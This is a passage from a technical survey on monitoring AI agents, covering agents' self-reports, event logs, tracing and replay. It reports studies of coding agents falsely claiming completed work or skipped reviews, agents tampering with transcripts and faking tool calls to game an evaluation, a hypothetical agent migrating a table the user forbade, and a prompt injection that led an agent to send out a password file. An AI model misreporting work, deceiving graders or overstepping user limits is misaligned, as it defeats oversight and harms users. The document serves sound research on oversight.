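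The models also recognised failure late. In runs that eventually failed, their predicted feasibility was above 70% even after they had used 60% of the budget, and they warned of failure only in the last fifth. Stopping a run when the model declared it impossible would still have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points.

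Lin and colleagues asked for these estimates on recorded runs because asking during a live run would have used up budget. Their experiment therefore measures how well agents forecast, while Liu and colleagues measured how a display affects what agents do. Neither group tested a display of the remaining context. But if a display can change how long an agent searches, a reviewer comparing two runs needs to know which readings each agent saw.

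### False and unsupported claims

Harness readings can be wrong if the program has a bug, but self-reports are a bigger worry. An agent can make a false or unsupported claim (error), leave out something the reader needs (omission), or mislead on purpose (deception). Error and deception differ in intent, which is much harder to measure than a mismatch between a report and a record.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. That is the share of reports, not claims. One bad claim was enough to count a report, and the 409 reports used in a later test had nearly six checkable claims each on average.

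The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated how much the agent had achieved. Only 6% misreported the result of a check, while 17% treated a real edit or check as proof of something it did not show. The sample contains only mistakes that users noticed, so subtler ones may be missing.

In one of these cases, the agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The tests and the push were real, but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the right one lacked the change the user had asked for. In another case, a real database migration, the agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes. Two tests passed and it reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes for any table that already had a multi-column key. A reader who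 checked only whether the tests had passed would have missed both problems.

Sometimes the agent reports a check it never ran. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a session that ended with "All tests pass", although the agent had only searched through the test files. In another session, the agent claimed to have created a pull request, a formal proposal to merge code, but the log contained no command to create one. These cases were checked by hand, but they don't show how common such claims are. The researchers also had a model count unsupported claims, but they draw no conclusion from that count because the model's judgements agreed poorly with human coding. Their cases come from SWE-chat, the same collection of sessions as the 37% figure.

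In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and checked which files the agents had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line of it. All the files for a task fitted in the model's context window, so a lack of space can't explain why an agent skipped one.

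In 774 of the 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Of those incomplete runs, 53% ended with a false claim of a full review, 27% with no mention of the gap and 20% with an admission. The models misled the reader in different ways. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 66%. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest.

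The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are other agents that do part of the work. Requiring them generally led agents to open more of the files. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent did not disclose the gap in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. A main agent that relies on its subagents' reports also has to check those reports.

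These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on small repositories with one-line instructions, where each task offered a shortcut that made the work look finished. In 12 runs, most set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and two did so twice. The tests differ in other ways, but together they suggest that false claims become more common as the work gets longer and more tedious. If so, self-reports are least reliable for long, tedious work, which is also where people most want to depend on them.

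### What reports leave out

A report has to leave out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the final reports in 5,115 sessions referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report made only four claims, so a low percentage is not a fault in itself.

More worryingly, the order of actions in the reports tended to match the log only when agents had followed their plans. When agents had abandoned their plans, the order tended to match the plan better than the log. A reader who knows the plan might find such a report reassuring because it confirms what they expected.

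Xu and colleagues measured how much omissions matter by asking a model the same questions after giving it different material. It scored 92.7% with the full context and 52.0% with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. The researchers had dropped questions that could not be answered at all from the full context, which favours the full context, but this changed the gap by less than one percentage point.

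The gap was nearly as large, 36 points, for questions that two other models both judged useful to a supervisor. It was still 35 points at the end of 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the bug. So an agent can succeed at a task and still report on it poorly. For example, an agent working on the web framework Django noticed that some users might get a server error if they changed their password and then opened the site on another device, but its progress reports did not convey this.

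Two human annotators classified 55% and 59% of the missing information as events the agent had mentioned in too little detail, and 42% and 34% as things it had not mentioned at all. Adding a bare mention did not help the model answer. Rewriting the reports at the same length, with access to the full context, raised the score by about eight points. Better reporting can therefore recover some of the missing information, but most of the gap remains.

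### Whether agents deceive

A false claim or a failure to report something does not show that an agent meant to mislead. Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition of a false claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the agent in the cases they examined may well have believed it had reached the state it described.

Training could lead an agent to make false claims without any plan to deceive. If graders see only a convincing final message, they may reward the agent for claiming success whether or not it did the work. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and then rewarded honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still made a false claim in 48% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training was the cause.

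One incident in 2026, in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation, provides stronger evidence of deliberate deception. Smyth and colleagues report METR's finding that some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with the transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, which are hard to explain as careless summaries. However, one incident cannot show how often agents deceive in ordinary work.

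*AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but a reviewer with limited time should probably check claims of success first, whether or not the false ones are intentional.

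## What an event log contains and how it is written

An event is a record in the event log that describes one thing that happened in a run, such as a user's message or the result of a command. Each event has its own sequence number. How much a reviewer can later learn from an event depends on its fields and on whether it reached storage before any crash.

### The fields of an event

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program for running agents from a log. Each of its events has an identifier, a type, a payload (the content), the actor that produced it, a time and a pointer to the event that caused it. With these fields a reviewer can trace a result back to its origin. To judge whether the agent was allowed to do something, and what it had been told, the reviewer needs more:

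| Field | What it contains | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Run, agent and parent agent | Identifiers | To tell which agent acted and which agent, if any, started it |
| Sequence number | The event's position in the log | To establish the order of events |
| Time | Date and time, in one time zone | To match the log with records from other systems |
| Type | For example, "user message" or "tool call started" | To find all events of one kind |
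| Cause | The number of the event that led to this one | To connect a command with the model's request for it |
| Input | The message, prompt or exact command | To see what the agent was asked or tried to do |
| Result | The answer, output or error | To see what came back |
| Model version | The exact version that answered | To separate a change of model from a change of behaviour |
| Permission in force | What the harness allowed at that moment | To tell a forbidden action from a permitted one |
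| Pointer | The location and hash of large content | To keep events short without losing the text |

Each event has a sequence number as well as a timestamp because clocks on different machines can disagree and several events can share a timestamp. Having a single program number the events as they arrive avoids both problems. The event also contains a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the stored text. If someone alters that text, its hash no longer matches the one in the event.

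### Five events from the migration

Suppose the database migration starts at 09:00 and its harness writes four events per step, one at the start and one at the end of each model call and each tool call. The five events from that log shown here are invented, and they omit the run and agent identifiers that each would also contain.

```
{"seq": 42, "time": "09:05:00", "type": "user.message",
 "input": "Never touch the invoices table."}

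{"seq": 403, "time": "09:50:00", "type": "context.compacted",
 "replaced": "events 1-402", "summary": "store/summary-1"}

{"seq": 1178, "time": "11:26:30", "type": "model.started",
 "context": ["store/instructions", "store/summary-3", "events 1166-1177"]}

{"seq": 1180, "time": "11:26:40", "type": "tool.started", "cause": 1179,
 "permission": "write to all tables", "input": "migrate --table invoices"}

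{"seq": 1181, "time": "11:26:55", "type": "tool.finished", "cause": 1180,
 "result": "success, 48,210 rows copied", "output": "store/output-1181"}
```

Event 1179, not shown here, is the model's answer, along with the version of the model that gave it.

These events are enough to settle the dispute between the user and the agent. Event 42 shows that the user gave the instruction. The compaction event links to both the summary and the events it replaced, so the reviewer can compare them and see that the summary dropped the rule. The reviewer can also use event 1178 to reassemble what the model received just before it asked for the migration of `invoices`, and confirm that the rule was missing. The permission in event 1180 shows a second fault, which is that the harness had let the agent write to every table throughout. A better summary might have prevented the damage, and a database account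 without access to `invoices` would have prevented it even without one.

Event 1178 lists the parts of the context instead of repeating their text, as a stored request would. The harness stores each piece of text once, so the whole run takes up about 3 MB at four bytes per token (an illustrative figure). This works only if the parts can be put back together exactly as the harness did it, so the event should also include a hash of the text that the harness sent.

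### Recording inside the harness

The easiest place to capture events is inside the harness, which already handles every prompt and tool call. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, present a Python package that does this without changes to the agent's own code. It replaces each public method of the agent with a wrapper, which works like this:

1. The wrapper writes a "start" event with the method's name and a summary of its arguments.
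2. It runs the original method.
3. If the method succeeds, the wrapper writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper writes an "error" event and passes the error on.

AgentTrace sorts its records into three groups. Operational records cover method calls. Cognitive records contain prompts, answers and any plans or reasoning that the model returns in a recognisable format. Contextual records cover exchanges with databases, websites and files.

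AgentTrace can capture the agent's stated reasons, but a reviewer might not find the exact `migrate` command in its operational records because they contain summaries. Its contextual records include database queries, which AgentTrace collects by patching common Python libraries. It would probably miss what `migrate` did if the agent ran it as a separate program from the shell.

AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but report no measurements. They expect it to be low because a successful call usually produces only two events and the package forwards records in batches.

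They also designed the package so that a logging failure never stops the agent. If the package can't reach the remote system, it writes to a local file instead. That is sensible for debugging, but for an agent with write access to a live database, a team might prefer a harness that runs a command only after it has stored the "start" event. The agent would then stop whenever the log is unavailable, but it couldn't change a table without leaving a record.

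### Recording at the boundary

A program outside the harness can monitor what passes between the agent and everything else. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One program reads the agent's messages to and from the model where the encryption library handles them as plain text. Another records when processes start, open files and make network connections.

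The kernel can show that a process opened a file, but not which agent's decision led to it. AgentSight combines three clues to work this out:

- **Ancestry.** It tracks which process started which, so it can attribute a compiler's actions to the agent that launched the compiler.
- **Timing.** It links a model's answer to actions that follow within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text.** It looks for file names, addresses and commands from the model's answer in the actions that follow.

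A second language model then checks the combined trace for suspicious activity. In one test, the instructions in a software project led a coding agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt got the agent to send the system's password file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the attack.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three jobs:

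| Job | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown was 2.9%, which would add about five minutes to the three-hour migration (an illustrative figure). But each job ran only three times in each condition, with no range reported. The difference in the writing job was 1.1 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by more than that. The longest job took just over two minutes, so the results don't show how the tool performs over hours of events.

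The clues can also fail, for example when the agent asks a database server to run a stored procedure. The agent's process didn't start the server, so ancestry doesn't connect them, and the work may begin long after the 500-millisecond window ends. AgentSight would capture the agent's connection to the database and might capture the command, but it would not capture the changes to rows on another machine.

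A tool gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through, is a simpler boundary. It can log each call and its result, and it can identify the caller if the caller supplies an identifier. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, for instance, calls to tools that use MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools) go through a proxy. The proxy receives a token tied to the session, then fetches the real credentials from a separate store. It could therefore attribute each call to its session, although the post does not describe a log there.

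A gateway records only what goes through it. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that planning, local tools and calls that bypass the gateway need instrumentation elsewhere. A team that wants to record both the agent's stated reasons and its actual effects will probably need to do so in two places and link the records with a shared identifier.

### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with accompanying software, for recording what programs do. Its basic unit is the span, which represents one timed operation and has a name, a start, an end, some attributes and usually a parent span. A trace is the tree of spans for one piece of work. Two steps of the migration could look like this:

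```
invoke_agent migration-agent
├── chat example-model
├── execute_tool run_command
├── chat example-model
└── execute_tool run_command
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and related documents define common names for agents, models, tools and token counts. A team that uses these names can change the tool that displays its traces without rewriting all its instrumentation. The conventions also define separate fields for the requested model and the model that answered. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a request for `gpt-4o` might get an answer from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`.

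However, the conventions leave out message content by default. A default trace of event 1180 would show that the agent had used `run_command` and for how long, but not the word `invoices`. A team can put the content in the span or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for large or sensitive production systems, because the store can have its own access rules. Software that creates the spans may have different defaults. Of the agent frameworks that Cloudflare documents for its tracing service, Flue stores messages and tool results unless a developer turns this off, while Think stores them only if a developer turns it on.

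The conventions also lack a field for the permission an agent is acting under. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* argues that the agent's identifier, name and version suit a developer tracing a fault. An auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent and under what limits, so a team would have to add its own attribute to record this.

These conventions are not final. OpenTelemetry set up a group to write them in April 2024 and moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, according to a notice at the old address. When Wang, who writes for a company that sells agent infrastructure, checked the new repository on 21 August 2026, the conventions were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Names have already changed once, when version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Older instrumentation still uses the old names by default,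 so two programs can both follow OpenTelemetry and label the same fact differently. For this reason, it is worth storing the version of the conventions with every trace.

### Why long spans are a problem

OpenTelemetry's software normally sends a span to storage only after the span has ended. According to the OpenTelemetry reference for Ruby, even a forced export covers only spans that have ended. This works for a half-second web request, but a single `invoke_agent` span covering an eight-hour run reaches storage only after eight hours. The model and tool calls inside it arrive as they finish, but the parent span that connects them is missing until the run ends.

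A crash in the seventh hour loses the outer span and any operation still open. The finished calls survive if the software had already exported them. The open operation may well be the one the reviewer most wants to see, because it was running at the time of the crash.

OpenTelemetry's *Long-running PHP Servers* advises against the same pattern in ordinary software, calling a single span that lasts until the server shuts down "not useful telemetry". In a feature request to the project, the developer mladjan-gadzic describes processes that run for hours while nobody can tell whether they are still active. His team sends a log record when a span starts, another when it ends, and "heartbeat" records at regular intervals in between. The start record survives a crash, and if the heartbeats stop, an observer knows something is wrong.

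Writing an event at the start and end of every step has much the same effect. At the migration's pace, an eight-hour run has 960 steps (illustrative figures), so the log would grow every few seconds. A crash would usually leave at most one model or tool call without a result.

A team that still wants traces can split the run into several traces, each with its own outer span. Cloudflare makes one trace per turn, which is a request to the agent and the agent's response, and connects the turns with a shared conversation identifier. Honeycomb, another tracing service, groups traces the same way.

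Turns are a poor unit for long independent work, however. The migration continues for 175 minutes after the user's message at minute 5 with no further user messages, so the second turn would be almost as long as the whole run. Starting a new trace after each compaction or each group of tables would be better.

Traces can also be incomplete on purpose. Cloudflare warns that its traces are not a lossless record and that it may truncate long messages and results. Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to find slow operations but not to establish whether an agent touched `invoices`. Traces are therefore useful alongside an event log, but relying on them instead of one is risky.

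### Anthropic's session log

At first, Anthropic ran each agent's harness, working files and session log together in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers could watch a stream of events from outside, but a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same. To investigate, they had to open a shell inside the container, which often held user data.

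The current design of Managed Agents, which Anthropic described in April 2026, splits this into three parts that can fail separately: the session, which is the log, the harness, and the sandbox, where the agent's code runs and its files are. Four operations connect the harness to the log:

- `emitEvent(id, event)` adds an event to a session.
- `getEvents()` reads a chosen slice of the log, such as the few events before a particular action.
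- `wake(sessionId)` starts a new harness for an existing session after the old one has failed.
- `getSession(id)` gives that new harness the event log, so that it can continue from the last event.

Because the harness doesn't need to store anything itself, any new copy can take over. The harness can also rearrange or shorten events before passing them to the model, without altering the stored ones. This lets Anthropic adjust how it manages context as models change.

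The split also made the service faster. Previously, every session had to wait for a container before the model could start, even if the session never used one. Now a harness can start as soon as it has read the pending events from the log, and it can request a container later if it needs one. The median wait for the first token of a response fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%. Most of this gain seems to come from skipping unnecessary containers. These figures don't measure the overhead of logging, which Anthropic does not report.

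Resuming from the last event is simple if the crash happens between steps. But suppose the migration's harness crashes at 11:26:50, while `migrate --table invoices` is running. The last event is 1180, "tool started", and there is no result. The log doesn't show whether the command finished, stopped halfway or never reached the database. If the new harness runs the command again, it may copy every row twice.

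A similar problem arises when a sandbox fails. In Managed Agents, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model may retry in a new sandbox. Anthropic does not explain how the service avoids repeating an action that had already taken effect. The safest approach is to check the outside system before retrying, here by counting the rows in the new table. Another option is to attach an idempotency key, a unique label for the operation, which lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeat, provided that system checks the key.

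### Computing the current state from the log

In most programs, the current state is the main record, and any log is a by-product. Event sourcing reverses this. The program stores only the events and computes the state from them, as a bank can compute a balance from a list of deposits and withdrawals. It starts with an empty state and applies one rule repeatedly:

state after event *n* = update(state after event *n* − 1, event *n*)

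For the migration, the state might be a list of finished tables, and the update would add a table whenever a `migrate` command succeeded. The program can compute the list at any point in the log by applying the updates up to that point. The same calculation can produce short summaries for the agent or an observer. The list would also include `invoices`, because the update depends only on whether the command succeeded, not on whether the user had allowed it.

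Two recent designs build whole agent systems on this idea. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) uses it to control what agents may change. An agent cannot write to the project or the log directly. It submits a proposal in a fixed format, such as a change to a file, and an ordinary program called the orchestrator checks the proposal against the rules for that task. The orchestrator then rejects or applies the proposal, records what happened and recomputes the task list. A finished task cannot be reopened, so a bug found later becomes a new task.

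Nakajima's ActiveGraph uses small units called behaviours instead of such a central program. Each behaviour runs when certain kinds of events occur. It may call a model or a tool, and it writes the outcome as new events, which can trigger other behaviours. The demonstration, which researches three companies for an investor, produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A reader can trace a claim in a final memo back to the document it came from and the model call that produced it.

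ESAA is better for preventing a bad change, because the agent's changes must go through an orchestrator before they reach the files. ActiveGraph is better for explaining how a result was produced, because it stores the full model and tool responses with their causes. The evidence for both is thin. Nakajima does not claim that ActiveGraph improves an agent's work. For ESAA, dos Santos Filho reports two case studies, and in the first he simulated the orchestrator with existing coding tools.

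In the second case study, a dashboard for a clinic, four agents completed 30 tasks over about 15 hours, but the log contained only 86 events and took up about 15 KB. It recorded when an agent claimed or completed a task, but not the file changes. Dos Santos Filho argues that a reader can infer the missing events from the others. A reader can infer that an agent probably changed some files, but not which lines, and a reviewer would want to see those lines.

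ESAA also checks its own records by recomputing the task list from the log and comparing the hash of the result with the stored hash. Both case studies passed this check. But the hash covers the task list and related project information, not the code, so the check can't detect that a file differs from what the agent proposed. In the migration, a check like this could confirm that the list of finished tables matched the log even if the tables were empty.

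The description of ESAA is also inconsistent about whether logging comes before acting. Dos Santos Filho states that ESAA records an event before any irreversible effect, but his step-by-step account has the orchestrator write the files first and add the events afterwards. If it crashed between those two steps, the files would have changed with no record in the log. AgentTrace avoids this by writing one event before the action and another after it.

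### Rebuilding, replaying and running again

People use "replay" for three operations that answer different questions:

| Operation | Does it call the model? | Does it run the tools? | Question it could answer about the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the state | No | No | Which tables had the agent finished by minute 100? |
| Replay stored responses | No | No | Does the harness still build the same contexts from the same responses? |
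| Run the model again | Yes | Yes, unless the tester replaces them | Would the agent have left `invoices` alone if the summary had kept the rule? |

Rebuilding the state only requires applying the update rule to the events. It doesn't require stored prompts, so even a sparse log like the clinic's is enough.

Replaying stored responses means running the program's code again with model and tool responses taken from the log. ActiveGraph finds each response by hashing the request. In strict mode, it compares each new event with the original and stops at the first difference. A behaviour that reads the computer's clock would fail this test because the time has changed since the first run. Nakajima therefore requires behaviours to take times and random identifiers from the log or from ActiveGraph itself.

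Two runs of Nakajima's demonstration produce identical logs because both use recorded responses. As he acknowledges, a model can answer the same prompt differently, so the identical logs do not show that a live agent would repeat itself. A replay can show that the code behaves consistently, but it provides no new evidence about the model.

To learn about the model, a tester has to run it again, which ActiveGraph supports with forks. A fork copies the log up to a chosen event, lets the tester change something and continues with live calls. If a tester forks a 200-step run at step 150, the earlier steps need no new calls because their responses come from the log. For the migration, a tester could fork at event 403, add the `invoices` rule to the summary and see what the agent does when it reaches that table. They would have to do this several times because the agent may act differently in each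 run.

They would also need a copy of the database as it stood at 09:50, which the event log does not contain. Min and colleagues could restore their simulated apps, but a live system can be restored only if someone has saved a backup or snapshot.

Stored responses take up space, and Nakajima notes that replay gets slower as a log grows. ActiveGraph has no checkpoints yet, so it would have to replay a million-event run from the beginning. A program that saved the computed state every thousand events, for example, could start from the latest saved state, but it would still need to keep the older events for the reviewer.

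### What replay cannot reverse

Suppose the agent emails the finance team at 11:28 to say that `invoices` has moved to the new system. The harness stores the text of the email and the mail server's reply accepting it.

When the state is rebuilt from these events, it records the email as sent. Replaying the stored responses returns the server's old reply without contacting the server. Running the model again with a working email tool may send the same people a second email, perhaps with different wording. If the tester replaces the tool with a stand-in, no email goes out.

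Going back to an earlier point in the log doesn't retrieve the email either. The program can compute the state as it was at 11:27, but the message is already on someone else's server, and the finance team may have acted on it. Nakajima acknowledges that in ActiveGraph, too, a tool that changes the outside world does so the first time it runs, and only the record of the change can be replayed. The agent or a person can send a correction, which the harness logs as another event. Someone can also repair `invoices` from a backup, but the command in event 1180 does not contain the old rows.

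## Turning the log into a view the agent and the observer can use

By the end of the database migration, the event log contains about 1,440 events with 720,000 tokens of stored text (illustrative figures). That is too much for the agent to take in at once, or for an observer to read in the minute they have to decide whether to stop the run. Zhou and colleagues describe observability as the part of a harness that makes an agent's work visible to developers, operators and the agent itself. A complete log provides the material for this, but someone still has to find the few facts that matter at that moment.

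It is hard to know which part of the log to read. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that a single model call is too small a unit to observe and a whole run takes a lot of work to examine. A cause can also come many steps before its effect, as when an out-of-date note at step 3 leads to a failure at step 18. But a program can read every event and compute a view, which is a short summary of the run's state for a particular reader.

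### How a fold works

A fold is a program that updates a state with each event in turn, as in event sourcing. It handles each event once, so it can keep up with a run in progress. The state stays small as long as the program keeps totals instead of every value.

Suppose the migration's fold counts finished tables, copied rows and failed commands. It processes every event, but only the results of `migrate` commands change these counts. Here are four such results, all invented:

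| Event | Result | Tables finished | Rows copied | Failed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 206 | `countries`, 240 rows | 1 | 240 | 0 |
| 226 | `currencies`, 160 rows | 2 | 400 | 0 |
| 246 | `customers`, error | 2 | 400 | 1 |
| 266 | `customers`, 12,000 rows | 3 | 12,400 | 1 |

The harness could then show the agent this view:

```
FINISHED  3 of 60 tables
ROWS      12,400 copied, including everything through event 266
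FAILED    1 command (event 246)
USER      "Never touch the invoices table." (event 42)
```

The second line gives the total's coverage, the range of events it includes. The agent needs this because the harness usually passes it the latest raw results along with the view, so the agent would also see that it had just copied 12,000 rows from `customers`. If the line read only "12,400 copied", the agent could not tell whether the total already included those rows, and it might add them again and report 24,400.

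The last line would keep the `invoices` rule in the agent's context through all three compactions. That line is there only because a programmer decided that the fold should copy the user's messages word for word.

### One log, two views

Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who work at Salesforce, published a detailed test of this approach in September 2026. Their program reads an agent's session file while the agent is still writing it, and uses the events to update a state containing the goal, the current activity, unfinished tool calls, counters, files touched, and values found in tool results. The program is fast enough for this use. In a single timing, it turned 104 MB of session files into 16,737 events in 0.4 seconds.

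The program makes two views from this state. The observer gets a web page with the goal, the current activity, any warnings and links to the underlying records. The page also shows when the program last updated it and how many records the program could not read. The agent gets a short block of text, which the harness recomputes every five steps.

Some events can be interpreted correctly only after later ones arrive. For example, an interrupted turn looks like one in progress until the user sends another message while some tool calls have no results. The program then writes a new summary of that turn and keeps the old one, marked as superseded, so a reader can still find out what the observer saw at the time.

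### The observer test

For the observer's side, Pakhomov and Nijkamp used their twelve large sessions and had a program generate 70 questions of six kinds:

- What did the user last ask for?
- How many turns have there been?
- Which tool has the agent used most?
- Which files has it touched?
- What was the last error?
- Which tool calls are still waiting for a result?

Language models stood in for the human observer. Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered from three texts. One was the view. Another was the "raw tail", the last 100,000 characters of the session file. The third was a "flat log", a condensed version of the whole run, cut off at the same length. A program graded the answers. These are the results for Sonnet 5:

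| Text | Accuracy | Input tokens for all 12 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| View | 0.87 | 57,000 |
| Flat log | about 0.62 | 479,000 |
| Raw tail | 0.48 | 779,000 |

Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 with the view. The view used 14 to 15 times fewer input tokens than the raw tail and cost 5 to 7 times less, depending on the model. Haiku with the view was also far more accurate than Sonnet with the raw tail and cost about a thirtieth as much.

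The view helped most with questions about the whole run. Sonnet scored 0.13 on listing the touched files when it had only the raw tail, and 1.0 with the view. The raw tail scored 0.83 on the user's latest request, which was easier to find near the end of the file. The question about unfinished tool calls was almost useless as a test, because the right answer was "none" in eleven of the twelve sessions.

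The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how useful the view would be to a real observer, because the researchers designed the questions alongside the view, which has a field for each. As they acknowledge, a program could look up all six answers in the state and score nearly 1.0 without a language model. The token savings are more likely to carry over to real use, but only for questions that the view covers. The researchers also did not test a reader that could search the whole file, as an engineer with a real log probably would.

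In the migration, the choice of fields can affect whether an observer sees the `invoices` rule. A field for the user's latest request would display the rule for almost the entire run, because the user sends nothing after minute 5. But if the user had asked for a progress update at minute 60, that question would have replaced the rule, and an observer would have had no warning when the agent reached the table.

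### The agent test

The agent had to follow a chain of 120 files, each containing a number and the name of the next file, and report the sum of the numbers. It could not search the files, so it had to open them one at a time.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared three set-ups on the same 30 chains. In the first, the agent saw the view and its last five raw steps. In the second, it saw its full history and was told to write a short note, which they call a scratchpad, at every step. In the third, it saw its full history without that instruction.

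| Set-up | Correct sums | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| View and last five steps | 30/30 | $1.59 |
| Full history with scratchpad | 30/30 | $0.97 |
| Full history alone | 8/30 | $7.13 |

The costs can't be compared fairly because the first two set-ups used prompt caching and the third did not. In an earlier experiment, caching lowered the cost of using the full history to about $1.06 per run but did not reduce the failure rate, and all ten cached runs failed.

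An overflowing context window does not explain the failures either. With the full history, the context reached only about 33,000 tokens per call by the end of the chain, about a sixth of a 200,000-token window. The context included every number the agent needed, but the agent usually still got the sum wrong.

### What made the difference

The researchers tried many other set-ups on chains of 120 files. Most of these runs used an earlier protocol in which the researchers made some tool calls fail. With the full history, the agent succeeded in 7 of 30 runs under that protocol and 8 of 30 without the planted errors, so the errors had little to do with its failures.

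| What the agent had at each step | Correct sums | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Last five steps and ten earlier ones retrieved from the stored trace | 0/10 | $1.52 |
| A running summary with no length limit | 3/10 | $2.84 |
| The view with every number but no total | 4/10 | $2.14 |
| The view with its total, and the full history | 10/10 | $7.63 |
| Its own notes, with older tool results hidden | 10/10 | $2.98 |
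| A total from a fifteen-line program, and the last five steps | 10/10 | $0.67 |

Two of these rows separate the effect of the total from the effect of a short context. With a short view but no total, the agent succeeded only 4 times in 10 because it made mistakes adding up the numbers at the end. With the total and the full history, it succeeded every time, even though the context was long. So the total made the answers accurate, and the short context mainly made the runs cheaper.

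Retrieval failed even though the whole trace was in storage. The harness selected only the ten earlier steps whose wording best matched the latest result, but the sum required every step, so a better ranking would not have helped. An external log therefore helps the agent only if the harness works out what the agent needs and puts it in the context.

The scratchpad shows that the agent could do the arithmetic when it added one number at a time and had trouble only when it left the addition until the end. A calculator tool had a similar effect, with 10 of 10 sums correct, but the extra calls raised the cost to $14.88 per run.

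Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest that a developer can check, before running anything, whether the context for each step contains the current partial result. This test fits the results from all their set-ups, but they used it to predict a result only once, for the agent with notes and hidden tool results.

In the first version, the researchers limited the summaries to about 400 words, and the agent failed all six runs on chains of 30 and 60 files. Without the limit, it succeeded in 3 of 5 runs at 30 files and 4 of 5 at 60, but only 3 of 10 at 120. A team that tests compaction only on short runs could easily miss this decline.

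The fifteen-line program searched the agent's past results for numbers, added them up and put the total at the top of the context. In these tests it was as accurate as the full view and cost less than half as much, so the rest of the system isn't needed just to finish the chain. The researchers justify the rest by the observer's page and by the ability to trace each total back to its source.

### When the order matters

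A fixed total is useful only when the task needs it. To test this, Pakhomov and Nijkamp changed the chain so that the agent had to add the first number, subtract the second, add the third, and so on. If the files contain 5, 3 and 8, the right answer is 5 − 3 + 8 = 10, but the view shows a total of 16. The agent cannot get from 16 to 10 without the original numbers and their order.

| Set-up | 60 files | 120 files |
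|---|---|---|
| View | 3/10 | 0/10 |
| Full history alone | 6/10 | 0/10 |
| Full history with scratchpad | 5/5 | 9/10 |

The gap between the view and the full history at 60 files could be chance, since each had only ten runs. The scratchpad's advantage is much clearer. An agent that writes its own notes can read the task, see that the signs alternate and keep the right total, whereas the fold kept adding because its programmer wrote it to add.

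A programmer could easily write a fold with alternating signs, but they would have to know the task beforehand. The migration has the same problem. A count of copied rows can't show whether the agent copied each table before the tables that refer to it. Unless someone expected that question and added a field for it, answering it requires going back to the log.

### Requirements worth keeping

Pakhomov and Nijkamp derive eleven requirements from failures during development. Some concern details of extracting values with a language model, but these five should apply to most folds:

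| Requirement | What went wrong without it | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Include facts as well as references | The view named files without their contents, so the agent kept reading them again | Show the column types the agent chose, as well as the file that contains them |
| Never cut anything silently | The view showed the last 40 of about 61 values and gave no sign that any were missing | Write "20 of 41 finished tables shown" |
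| Keep track of where each value came from | The fold merged equal numbers from different files | Count two tables of 500 rows as 1,000 rows |
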